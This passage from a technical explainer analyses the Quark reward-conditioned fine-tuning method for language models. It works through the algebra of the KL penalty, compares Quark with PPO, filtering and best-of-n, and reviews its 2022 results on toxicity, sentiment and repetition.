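| awful | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.00000005 | 0.029 |

In reinforcement learning, β determines how much a given difference in reward matters, while in Quark it determines how much of the original distribution stays in the mixture. The same value of β therefore doesn't mean the same strength in both methods.

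Quark's optimum also treats all outputs outside the best bin alike, however bad they are. "Fine" and "awful" both fall to 1/21 of their original probability, whereas exponential reweighting nearly eliminates "awful" and leaves noticeably more of "fine". Quark's column would stay the same even if the scorer rated "awful" at −5, so the method gives no extra protection against the worst outputs.

The table covers only the first round. As better samples enter the pool, the best bin changes and so does Quark's target, whereas exponential reweighting has one fixed target for a given scorer and β.

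### Bad outputs are imitated under their own tags

Nothing in Quark's objective directly lowers the probability of a bad output. Training on an "awful" sample raises the probability of "awful" under tag 1, the worst bin's tag. Half of that bin's samples are "awful", so the optimal probability of "awful" under tag 1 is (0.5 + 0.05 × 0.10) / 1.05, or about 0.48, nearly five times the original 0.10.

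"Awful" becomes rare under the best tag only because probabilities must add up to 1. Raising the probability of "kind" lowers that of every other word, including the harmless "fine".

Averaged over the five tags, the probability of "awful" is (0.48 + 4 × 0.0048) / 5, or about 0.10, the same as in the original model. The first-round samples come from that model, so the five bins together reproduce its distribution, and so does the average of the five optima. At this stage, the model has learned to sort its existing behaviour by tag and hasn't lost any of it. Later rounds shift the average because new samples from the best tag make up a growing part of the pool.

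In the simplest policy-gradient methods, a bad sample has the opposite effect. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, from an online course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, multiplies each sample's log-probability by its advantage, which is its reward minus the batch's average reward. Training then makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The average reward in the example is 0.68, so "awful" has an advantage of −0.58, and sampling it directly lowers its probability.

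Unlikelihood training also acts directly, on whichever tokens a program has listed as unwanted. Lu and colleagues combined it with Quark for the repetition task, and the effect on the optimum is easy to work out. Suppose the objective gains a term α log(1 − p(c)) for one unwanted token c. Repeating the derivation gives:

p*(c) = [q(c) + β p₀(c)] / (1 + β + α)

With α = 1, "awful" falls from 0.0048 to 0.0024 under the best tag and from 0.48 to 0.25 under the worst. The added term therefore suppresses the word under every tag, unlike Quark's own loss.

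### What Quark leaves out of PPO

| | Quark | PPO with a KL penalty | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | One score per text | One score per text | A list of unwanted tokens at each position |
| Effect of a bad example | More likely under its own tag | Less likely | Listed tokens become less likely |
| Penalty for leaving the original model | Exact KL at each position, in the loss | Log-ratio for the sampled text, in the reward | None |
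| Other models in memory | Original model | Original model and value model | None |

PPO needs two extra models during training, a value model and the original model. Quark uses its bins in place of the value model, but it still has to run the original model at every training step to compute the penalty.

Quark also doesn't use clipping. It treats the samples as ordinary training text, so there is no ratio of new to old probabilities to clip. An insult sampled in the first round is still a valid example of low-scoring text ten rounds later, so the model can keep learning from it.

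PPO subtracts its penalty from the reward and must then use the noisy total to determine which tokens to change. Quark's penalty is a smooth function of the model's probabilities, so its gradient applies directly to every token in the vocabulary, which Lu and colleagues suggest may make optimization easier. But Quark computes its penalty on text from the pool, including old text. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, reinforcement learning estimates its penalty on samples from the model in training, so the penalty covers what the model currently writes.

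Lu and colleagues also count it as an advantage that Quark needs no schedule for adjusting β. In the method of Ziegler and colleagues, a controller raised β when the measured divergence was above a target and lowered it when below. According to Lambert, who teaches the RLHF Book course, the controller capped the relative error at 20% and changed β by a tenth of the result, so a single step could change β by at most 2%. This advantage has since shrunk. Lambert gives the example of open-instruct, a current codebase for training language models, which applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss.

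### How much the penalty helps

Lu and colleagues trained the toxicity model with no penalty, with an approximate one and with the exact one, and compared the results on validation prompts:

| Penalty | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 |
| Approximate | 0.194 | 0.038 | 13.86 |
| Exact | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 |

The exact penalty produced the most fluent text but made it very slightly more toxic. The approximate penalty produced less fluent and more toxic text than using no penalty, which Lu and colleagues tentatively attributed to noise in the approximation. Diversity was nearly the same in all three runs.

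The algebra points to a simpler explanation. The approximate penalty replaces the sum over the vocabulary with log [p₀(y) / pθ(y)] for the sampled text alone. Substituting it into the objective gives:

log pθ(y) − β [log p₀(y) − log pθ(y)] = (1 + β) log pθ(y) − β log p₀(y)

The last term doesn't depend on θ, so it has no effect on training. The remaining terms give the plain imitation gradient multiplied by 1.05, and the Adam optimizer that Lu and colleagues used largely cancels such a constant factor. The approximate penalty therefore doesn't pull the model towards the original. Kezhao Liu uses a similar case as a counterexample to choosing penalties by how well they estimate the value of the KL divergence. In that case, a single-sample estimate of the divergence is applied directly as a loss.

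If the approximate penalty amounts to no penalty, the 0.57 difference in perplexity between the first two rows of the table should be due to chance. The gap between no penalty and the exact penalty is also 0.57, so this comparison is poor evidence that the exact penalty improves fluency.

A second experiment gives it better support, because a trend across several settings is less likely to be due to chance than a difference between two runs. When Lu and colleagues increased β step by step, perplexity fell and toxicity rose slightly, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

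Removing the penalty also removes the floor of 1/21, but in the table this lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.035 to 0.031. The floor therefore seems to explain little of the remaining toxicity. Most of it probably comes from imperfect learning, such as on contexts unlike anything in the best bin.

The penalty mattered more in Abadal Lloret and colleagues' toxicity experiment, where it kept the model from writing gibberish. Lu and colleagues' model didn't write gibberish even without a penalty, and its perplexity was 13.29. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including the wording of the tags, and neither paper isolates the cause.

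In principle, Quark's form of the penalty is a weak defence against gibberish. Suppose the model moves half of its probability to a nonsense token that the original model would choose one time in a million. KL(original‖tuned) is then only 0.69, because the probabilities of the original model's usual words have only halved. KL(tuned‖original), which is the order used in reinforcement learning, is about 6.2. If nonsense had already filled the best bin, Quark's optimum at β = 0.05 would still give that bin 95% of the weight. The penalty can therefore protect the model only earlier, by slowing its drift while most samples in the bin are still coherent.

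Abadal Lloret and colleagues dropped the penalty for summarization because β had little effect on training. They then measured how well the starting model could predict the summaries. Quark's had a perplexity of 1.82, compared with 1.96 for the starting model's own summaries and 2.29 for PPO's, so Quark hadn't drifted into text that the starting model was unlikely to produce. They also dropped the penalty for dialogue, so they didn't need to keep a reference model in memory.

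They credit the clearer task and the better starting model, but the sampling settings also changed. For toxicity, they sampled from the model's full distribution. For summarization, they used nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, so odd tokens were less likely to enter the pool. I expect careful sampling to have some of the same effect as the penalty, but nobody seems to have tested the two separately.

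### The equation and the code

Lu and colleagues' paper includes a short Python version of the loss that computes KL(tuned‖original), the reverse of the order in the equation. The code uses *torch.nn.functional.kl_div*, a function from the machine-learning library PyTorch. It passes the original model's log-probabilities as the first argument, "input", and the tuned model's as the second, "target". With the settings in the code, the function multiplies each target probability by the target's log-probability minus the input's.

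The order matters a great deal for the floor. With the reversed penalty, a token that never occurs in the bin has this optimum:

p*(v) = p₀(v) × exp(D − 1/β)

Here D is the divergence between the tuned and original models in that context. With β = 0.05, the exponent is D − 20. If the bin matches the original model except that it lacks "awful", the probability of "awful" is about 2 in ten billion, instead of 0.0048.

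The printed code also uses PyTorch's default averaging, which divides the penalty by the size of the vocabulary as well as by the number of positions. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the penalty is about 50,000 times weaker than in the equation. Anyone who copied the code as printed would train with almost no penalty.

The listing is only an illustration, since the experiments used a batched version written for models like GPT-2. Lu and colleagues also repeated the equation in its original order on their conference poster. The figure of 0.0048 therefore applies to the published equation, but not necessarily to the models behind the published results. Researchers who rerun the released code should check the argument order and the averaging before interpreting β.

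It is similarly unclear whether Quark's training loss includes an entropy bonus, which some methods use to keep outputs varied by encouraging the model to spread its probability more evenly over possible tokens. Neither Quark's equation nor the printed code includes one, though Lu and colleagues mention it as an option. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Quark's first author, Ximing Lu, lists entropy regularization among Quark's training objectives. That paper's version of the equation omits the term, with a note that it can be added when needed, and its own runs used a coefficient of either 0.05 or 0.

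Abadal Lloret and colleagues include the bonus in their loss with a coefficient of 0.06. In the three-word example, a bonus of that size would raise the probability of "awful" under the best tag from 0.0048 to 0.0066, slightly weakening the suppression.

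## Sampling from the best tag and retraining

One round of sorting and training can at best make the model reproduce the top fifth of what the original model already writes. Quark goes further by using the partly trained model to write more training data. In the loop Lu and colleagues describe, the original model first writes one continuation for every training prompt, without a tag. Quark sorts these into bins and trains a copy of the model for a fixed number of gradient steps on batches drawn from all the bins. The copy then writes one new continuation for every prompt under the best tag, and Quark sorts the whole pool again before the next round of training.

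Nothing leaves the pool, so the model keeps training on text from every earlier version of itself. The pool can also start from existing text, such as a supervised dataset, and any decoding method can be used to generate samples. For the repetition task, Lu and colleagues generated half the samples with nucleus sampling and half with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding causes more repetition, so the mixture gave them a wide range of scores to sort.

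### The toxicity run in numbers

For toxicity, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used five bins, a β of 0.05 and 8,000 gradient steps of 128 examples each, and sampled every 500 steps, 16 times in all. The run took about 100 GPU hours, or roughly a day on four graphics cards. The sentiment runs used the same settings and about as many GPU hours. The repetition run used the smallest GPT-2 but lasted 60,000 steps and took about 600 GPU hours.

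If the 16 rounds include the first samples from the original model, the final pool holds 1.36 million texts, and Perspective had to score every one. Lu and colleagues thank the Perspective team for supporting their requests for a higher quota.

The whole run draws 8,000 × 128 = 1.02 million training examples, fewer than the number of texts in the pool. Between two rounds of sampling, training draws 64,000 examples from a pool that keeps growing. Over the whole run, training therefore draws a text from the first round about 2.5 times on average, but has only about a 5% chance of drawing a text from the last round. Texts sampled late still matter even when training never draws most of them, because they raise the score that older texts need to stay in the best bin.

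### Why repeating the loop helps

An idealised example shows how the rounds build on each other. Suppose there is only one prompt, no two outputs have the same score, the model learns each bin's distribution perfectly, and there is no KL penalty. Each round adds 1,500 samples, and K is 5.

In the first round, the best bin holds the top 300 of the original model's 1,500 samples. After training, the model produces only text from the top 20% of the original distribution when given the best tag.

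The next 1,500 samples all come from that top 20%. The pool now holds 3,000 texts, so the best bin holds 600. Of these, 100 come from the old batch and 500 are the best third of the new batch. A third of 20% is 6.7%, so the best tag now stands for the top 6.7% of the original distribution.

The calculation for the old batch agrees, since 100 out of 1,500 is also 6.7%. In the third round, the same reasoning gives 2.9%.

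If Quark threw away the old samples each time, the best bin would hold a fifth of the new batch instead of a third. The share would then shrink by a factor of five in every round:

| Training round | All samples kept, as in Quark | Fresh pool each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 1 in 4,845 | 1 in 153 billion |

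After n rounds, the best tag stands for the top 1 in 5ⁿ if each round uses a fresh pool. If all samples are kept, it stands for the top 1 in (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) / 24, and this denominator grows much more slowly than 5ⁿ.

The slower growth has advantages. With a cumulative pool, the best bin gets larger every round, from 17,000 texts to 272,000 in the toxicity run, whereas with a fresh pool it would stay at 17,000. By the third round of the example, even a fresh pool's worst bin would hold text from the top 4% of the original distribution, so the model would have no bad text to contrast with the good. Lu and colleagues didn't test a fresh pool, so we don't know how much these advantages matter in practice.

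Adding the KL penalty changes the example very little. With one-word outputs and a β of 0.05, the best tag would stand for the top 6.9% in the second round instead of the top 6.7%. Imperfect learning probably matters more. In the last round of the toxicity run, training draws only about 12,800 examples from a best bin of 272,000, so the model can't fully learn to match the latest bin. Extra rounds also stop helping once the scorer no longer rates slightly better text above good text.

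### Changing how the model samples

Lu and colleagues tested parts of the loop by changing them one or two at a time and measuring the results on validation prompts:

| Source of new samples | Bins used for training | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct pairs | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tag (standard Quark) | All | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
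| Random tag | All | 0.286 | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Best tag | Best only | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Model without tags | Best only | 0.263 | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

If the original model generates all the samples, the pool grows but its average quality doesn't improve. In the idealised example, the best tag would still correspond to the top 20% of that model's outputs after any number of rounds. Sampling with random tags wouldn't improve the pool either, because the five bins together reproduce its distribution.

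The idealised example therefore predicts the same toxicity for both runs. Their measured average maximum toxicity is almost equal, at 0.286 and 0.291, but their toxicity probabilities differ more.

These runs give a rough estimate of how much repeated sampling contributes. Unmodified GPT-2 has an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 on the test prompts. Tagged training on the original model's samples lowers it to 0.291, and sampling with the best tag lowers it further to 0.194. About 70% of the total reduction is therefore achieved without adding better samples to the pool. Sampling with the best tag matters more for the toxicity probability, which falls by a factor of about five, from 0.183 with only the original samples to 0.035. The comparison mixes test and validation prompts, but standard Quark scores nearly the same on both.

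Lu and colleagues also varied how often they sampled, from once to 16 times in 8,000 steps. More frequent sampling made the output less toxic and more diverse. Perplexity first fell and then rose. They suggest that a larger pool at first reduces overfitting (learning the particular training texts too closely), and that the model later loses some fluency as it becomes less toxic. They chose 16, the most they tried, so more frequent sampling might have lowered toxicity further. Each extra round would have needed another 85,000 generations and as many queries to Perspective.

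### Training only on the best bin

Training on the other four bins can still help, even though only the best tag matters when the model is used. A real model uses the same parameters for every tag, so the lower bins can teach it grammar and how to stay on the topic of a prompt. An unrestricted model, which could learn each tag separately, would gain nothing from them.

Training on the best bin alone reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115, but the text became much worse. The distinct-pair score fell from 0.79 to 0.43 as the output became more repetitive. Repetition normally lowers perplexity, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, which indicates more unusual wording as well.

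Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfit to the texts in the best bin, which is consistent with how often training would have repeated them. If this run also used 8,000 steps of 128 examples, it drew from a fifth as many texts as standard Quark and so used each one five times as often. A text that stayed in the best bin from the first round to the last would have been used about 13 times, compared with 2.5 in standard Quark.

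The loss of diversity may also account for part of the lower toxicity. Both toxicity measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, and a model that writes similar continuations has fewer chances to write something toxic. If each continuation has a 2.9% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 0.52 when the 25 are independent but only 0.029 when all 25 are identical.

The two runs also stop at different points in the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. Training on the best bin with a larger β, or for fewer steps, might match standard Quark's toxicity and produce much better text than the table shows. Lu and colleagues report only one setting, and the shortcut's failure there doesn't show that the lower bins are necessary.

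### Filtered fine-tuning and best-of-n selection

Filtered fine-tuning, the obvious alternative to Quark, generates samples, keeps the good ones, and trains on them without tags. In the idealised example, it works as well as Quark, because imitating the top 20% of samples gives the same distribution with or without a tag in front. Any advantage of Quark must therefore come from how real models learn from limited data.

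The run without tags in Lu and colleagues' table is the simplest version of filtered fine-tuning. It does worse than standard Quark on all five measures, which they take as evidence that the tags are useful.

But the other run that trained on the best bin makes this hard to interpret. In that run, the same tag came before every prompt, so it carried no information about the quality of a text. A flexible model should learn the same behaviour with or without a constant token. Yet average maximum toxicity was 0.115 with the tag and 0.263 without it. Lu and colleagues don't explain the gap. It seems too large to be due to chance alone, so the two runs may have differed in some other way. Until someone repeats the runs, the table is weak evidence that tags beat filtering.

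Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged. It generates n outputs for each request and returns the one that the scorer rates highest. Best-of-5 is less strict than taking the top 20% of outputs, because there is a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance that all five outputs fall outside the top 20%. If the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.83 for best-of-5 and 0.90 for the top 20%.

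Best-of-n also has to generate and score n outputs for every request, and it needs a working scorer for as long as the model is in use. Quark does its sampling and scoring during training, and afterwards it needs only one generation with the best tag per request. But best-of-n can't overfit to its samples, because it doesn't train on them.

The two approaches can be combined by training a model on its own best-of-n outputs. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, RAFT, on mathematics problems. In each round, the model generates four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and RAFT trains it on the correct ones. The updated model generates the answers for the next round, so the gains can build up over the rounds, as they do in Quark.

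With a 7-billion-parameter model, RAFT raised average accuracy from 23.6% to 52.3%, close to PPO's 52.5%. A version with PPO-style clipping reached 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers. Filtering can therefore nearly match full reinforcement learning. RAFT is a stronger baseline than the run without tags in Lu and colleagues' table, though a check for correct answers is also a much cleaner signal than a toxicity score.

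*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) directly compares filtering to return conditioning. The experiments used fixed datasets of simulated robots walking, running and hopping, with one reward at the end of each episode. The Decision Transformer trained on all the data and had an average score of 75.39. A simpler network that imitated only the top 10% of episodes averaged 78.22 and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. It had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

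They also trained the Decision Transformer on only the top 10%, and its average fell to 72.90. Poor episodes seemed to help the model that conditions on reward, but not enough for it to beat plain filtering. The differences are small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 6 points for the two main methods and 11 for the filtered Decision Transformer. The order changed on two robot-arm tasks, where the filtered Decision Transformer succeeded 91% of the time, plain filtering 89% and the ordinary Decision Transformer 86%.

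Omori and colleagues argue that a return at the end of an episode only identifies which episodes were good, so conditioning on it should lead to roughly the same behaviour as filtering. That argument also applies to Quark's tags. But Omori and colleagues didn't use repeated sampling or measure the variety of the behaviour, where Quark's lower bins seemed to help most.

### Recent evidence on learning from poor samples

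Results from mathematical reasoning support the idea that training only on good samples reduces variety. Xiong and colleagues found that an improved version of RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down after about 100 rounds and was overtaken. RAFT's entropy, or the spread of its token probabilities, had dropped quickly, which left fewer different solutions to filter in later rounds. A change to the clipping that kept entropy higher also improved the later results.

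In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only to make its correct answers more likely and another only to make its wrong answers less likely. They then measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem was correct.

Training on correct answers helped with a single attempt, but beyond eight attempts the model did worse than before training. Training against wrong answers helped with any number of attempts up to 256 and kept entropy close to its original level. According to Zhu and colleagues, the results differ because raising the probability of a correct token also takes probability from good alternatives, whereas lowering the probability of a wrong token redistributes it among the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already were.

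Quark doesn't lower the probability of poor samples in this way, so the findings of Zhu and colleagues support keeping such samples but don't show that tagging them is the best way to use them.

Lowering the probability of poor samples can also harm training. Xiong and colleagues found that problems for which every sampled answer was wrong could seriously harm a simple policy-gradient method, and that dropping these problems gave the largest improvement. They suggest that when the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, lowering the probability of wrong answers is less stable than imitating correct ones. Quark avoids this instability because its loss contains only an imitation term and a penalty.

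Training on poor samples can help even when they aren't tagged. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions from a stronger model. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5% on mathematics whether it trained on solutions with correct or wrong final answers. On general reasoning, it scored 51.4% after training on the correct solutions and 66.2% after training on the wrong ones. Tian and colleagues argue that the wrong solutions contain many valid steps and are more varied, which makes overfitting less likely. The solutions labelled wrong may also be less flawed than they seem. An AI grader put 2,599 of the 3,660 faulty mathematics solutions in a category called "evaluation system" and only 195 in the one for logical errors.

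How close a poor sample is to a good one also seems to matter. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible but incorrect answers are much more effective in training than other negative examples. During one critical phase, each extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on the same idea by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. It also lists earlier methods that put a prefix before each whole solution, which is similar to Quark's use of tags. Quark gets near misses without a separate model, because its middle bins hold text that only just missed the best bin.

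Training can be more selective when a scorer can judge individual steps. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, trained coding agents on records of attempts to fix software. Discarding the failed attempts improved the share of problems solved by 2.4%. Keeping them, but computing no loss on the steps a critic model judged wrong, improved it by 3.7%. The bad steps stayed in the context, so the agent could learn to recover from them without learning to repeat them.

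These gains may not carry over to toxicity. A failed solution can contain many good steps, but a short insult has little to teach beyond grammar and relevance to the prompt. Training on insults without a tag would also teach the model to write them, as Gehman and colleagues found when they trained GPT-2 on toxic documents. Quark's tags let the model learn grammar from insults while associating the insults mostly with low-reward tags.

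## What the original experiments found

In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested whether Quark could make GPT-2's output less toxic, less repetitive and closer to a chosen sentiment. Quark did slightly better than PPO on toxicity and sentiment. It did worse than unlikelihood training on repetition, but combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

### Toxicity

The main test used GPT-2 large and the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Apart from PPO's, the rivals' figures come from Liu and colleagues. Those rivals work as follows:

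- PPLM adjusts the model's internal state during generation, using gradients from a classifier.
- GeDi reweights each next token with a smaller model that can write both wanted and unwanted text.
- DExperts favours tokens that a model trained on non-toxic text finds likely, and avoids those that a model trained on toxic text finds likely.
- DAPT trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text.

A second test used WritingPrompts, a creative-writing dataset that played no part in Quark's training.

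| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | WritingPrompts: average maximum toxicity | WritingPrompts: toxicity probability | WritingPrompts: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.572 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.544 | 0.590 | 36.20 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.261 | 0.050 | 91.16 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 42.53 |
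| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.442 | 0.363 | 38.11 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.234 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.193 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

On the main test, unmodified GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for about 5,200 of the 10,000 prompts. The number fell to about 440 with PPO and 350 with Quark. PPO achieved 93% of Quark's reduction in average maximum toxicity, so most of the benefit came from training against the scorer, which both methods do.

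Quark's lead over PPO was wider on WritingPrompts than on the main test (0.041 versus 0.022). Its toxicity probability was also lower on WritingPrompts, although unmodified GPT-2 was more toxic there. The training therefore carried over to a different kind of prompt.

The table's perplexities make the older methods look worse than they are, because their figures appear to be on a different scale, the one used by Liu and colleagues. Compared with unmodified GPT-2 on the same scale as each method, DExperts raised perplexity by about 27%, PPO by 26% and Quark by 10%. Quark still reduced fluency the least, but DExperts reduced it about as much as PPO, which is not clear from the table's raw figures.

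In one sample, GPT-2 continued the prompt "The reason why the Muslims were unable to" with text about an execution and a slaughter, while the Quark-trained model generated a continuation about lacking the infrastructure to support a city.

### Human ratings of toxicity

Lu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare Quark's continuations with each rival's, using 100 random prompts. Three people rated each pair of texts for toxicity, topicality and fluency. Each rival faced Quark in at most 200 pairs per dataset. In most pairs, the raters didn't pick either text as less toxic:

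| Rival | Quark less toxic | Rival less toxic | WritingPrompts: Quark less toxic | WritingPrompts: rival less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21% | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| PPLM | 20% | 8% | 25% | 8% |
| GeDi | 15% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| DAPT | 12% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 15% | 8% |

Human raters judged Quark less toxic, more topical or more fluent than a baseline in 32 of 36 comparisons across two datasets. The other four were ties. On the main dataset, Quark tied with PPO and DAPT on toxicity and with DExperts on topicality. On WritingPrompts, it tied with unmodified GPT-2 on topicality. Lu and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that raters found Quark better than every baseline on all three measures in both datasets.

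Quark and DAPT could tie in the human test even though DAPT's toxicity probability is ten times Quark's, because that probability measures how often at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, while the raters saw randomly chosen continuations. If continuations were independent, about 1.8% of DAPT's would be toxic, compared with 0.14% of Quark's and 0.18% of PPO's. In 200 pairs, raters would see about four toxic texts from DAPT and probably none from Quark or PPO. The human test is too small to confirm or refute differences in such rare outputs.

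Individual outputs from unmodified GPT-2 are rarely toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), which repeats the DExperts experiment, reports that 4.2% of the unmodified model's outputs scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, and none of the DExperts outputs did.

Quark's 21% to 7% lead over unmodified GPT-2 is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for its lead over PPO is weaker. Even if the 15% to 8% split on WritingPrompts came from 200 independent pairs, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. On the main dataset, raters saw no difference in toxicity between Quark and PPO, but they preferred Quark for topicality, by 22% to 14%, and for fluency, by 28% to 18%.

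### Sentiment

For sentiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They steered one model towards positive text and another towards negative text, then tested each on 5,000 neutral prompts and 2,500 prompts of the opposite sentiment. The table gives the share of continuations with the wanted sentiment:

| Method | Positive text from negative prompts | Positive text from neutral prompts | Negative text from positive prompts | Negative text from neutral prompts |
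|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00% | 50.02% | 0.92% | 49.98% |
| PPLM | 8.72% | 52.68% | 10.26% | 60.95% |
| CTRL | 18.88% | 61.81% | 20.95% | 62.37% |
| GeDi | 26.80% | 86.01% | 60.43% | 91.27% |
| DExperts | 36.42% | 94.46% | 64.01% | 96.23% |
| DAPT | 14.17% | 77.24% | 12.57% | 66.72% |
| PPO | 43.13% | 94.10% | 67.78% | 96.35% |
| Quark | 46.55% | 95.00% | 72.50% | 97.25% |

The best three methods performed almost equally well on neutral prompts. Prompts of the opposite sentiment were harder, and more than half of Quark's continuations of negative prompts were still negative. Steering continuations of positive prompts toward negative sentiment was much easier. Quark's perplexity was 14.54 in the positive direction and 14.72 in the negative direction, slightly better than PPO's 15.16 and 15.54. Unmodified GPT-2 had a perplexity of 11.42.

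Raters did distinguish Quark from PPO on sentiment. When the goal was positive text, they found Quark's more positive in 16% of pairs and PPO's in 6%. When the goal was negative text, they found Quark's more negative in 37% and PPO's in 21%. With 200 independent pairs in each direction, either split would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The human evidence that Quark beats PPO is therefore stronger for sentiment than for toxicity, perhaps because raters can see sentiment in almost any text.

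The difficulty of the task depends heavily on the set-up. In Li and colleagues' own sentiment experiments, both Quark and their token-level method produced the wanted sentiment more than 90% of the time.

### Repetition

The repetition experiment used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lu and colleagues first trained the model on the articles in the ordinary way, then applied Quark. They tested it by having it continue Wikipedia passages using greedy decoding.

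The comparison methods were ordinary training alone, unlikelihood training and SimCTG, which trains the model to keep its internal representations of different tokens apart. Raters scored the texts from 1 to 5. MAUVE is an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, and higher values mean a closer match.

| Method | Repeated pairs of tokens | Diversity | MAUVE | Human rating: fluency | Human rating: coherence | Human rating: overall |
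|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.21% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.89 | 2.55 | 1.96 |
| SimCTG | 67.36% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.93 | 2.68 | 2.08 |
| Unlikelihood training | 24.12% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 2.90 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Quark | 39.89% | 0.35 | 0.74 | 2.75 | 3.20 | 2.77 |
| Quark with unlikelihood training | 18.76% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Human-written text | – | – | – | 4.01 | 4.30 | 4.07 |

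Unlikelihood training did far better than Quark on the diversity score, even though Quark used that score as its reward. Lu and colleagues don't find this surprising, because unlikelihood training can act directly on each repeated token.

Combining Quark with unlikelihood training gave the paper's most impressive result, an overall rating 29% higher than that of unlikelihood training alone and only 0.20 below that of human-written text. This result is more convincing than the narrow wins over PPO because the gain is larger and doesn't depend on an automatic scorer, although agreement between raters was only moderate. The combined model was somewhat worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 27.97, compared with 24.23 after ordinary training and 26.22 after Quark alone.

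The samples suggest how the methods complement each other. Given a passage about a military officer, the ordinary model wrote that he was promoted to lieutenant colonel year after year. Unlikelihood training stopped this repetition, but the text degenerated into strings of symbols. Quark produced grammatical text with more varied ranks, though the officer was still promoted in nearly every sentence. The model trained with both methods wrote a fluent biography, but with contradictory dates, since the officer dies in 1953 and marries in 1963. Its training penalized repetition but included no check for factual accuracy.

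### How secure the margins are

Lu and colleagues give no error bars for the automatic results. With 10,000 test prompts, the difference between toxicity probabilities of 0.035 and 0.044 is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. But two training runs of the same method can also differ, and testing on more prompts wouldn't show by how much.

The ablations give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. The runs with no KL penalty and with the approximate penalty should have been nearly equivalent, yet their toxicity probabilities differed by 0.007, almost as much as Quark's and PPO's did. Their average maximum toxicity differed by only 0.002, far less than Quark's lead of 0.022. Quark's advantage on that measure therefore seems more reliable, although a single pair of runs is weak evidence. *UniDetox* (2025), a later paper on removing toxicity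 from models of up to 7 billion parameters, reports the mean and spread over five runs.

Some of Quark's lead over PPO could also come from tuning, since Lu and colleagues tuned several of Quark's settings but don't describe doing the same for PPO.

Like the toxicity test, the other two tasks use the same scorer for training and evaluation. This favours Quark and PPO over the older methods, as Deng and Raffel (2023) point out for the sentiment task in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. It doesn't bias the comparison between Quark and PPO, because both trained on the same scorer.

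### Later comparisons with Quark

Many later papers compare a new method with Quark by copying its 2022 scores, even though Perspective has changed since then. Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' outputs in mid-2023 but kept the published figures for Quark and PPO. They reasoned that both had trained on Perspective, so a new version of it would have led to different models. Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored Quark a few months later, which allows a fairer comparison:

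| Method | Average maximum toxicity, 2022 paper | Average maximum toxicity, rescored in 2023 | Toxicity probability, 2022 paper | Toxicity probability, rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
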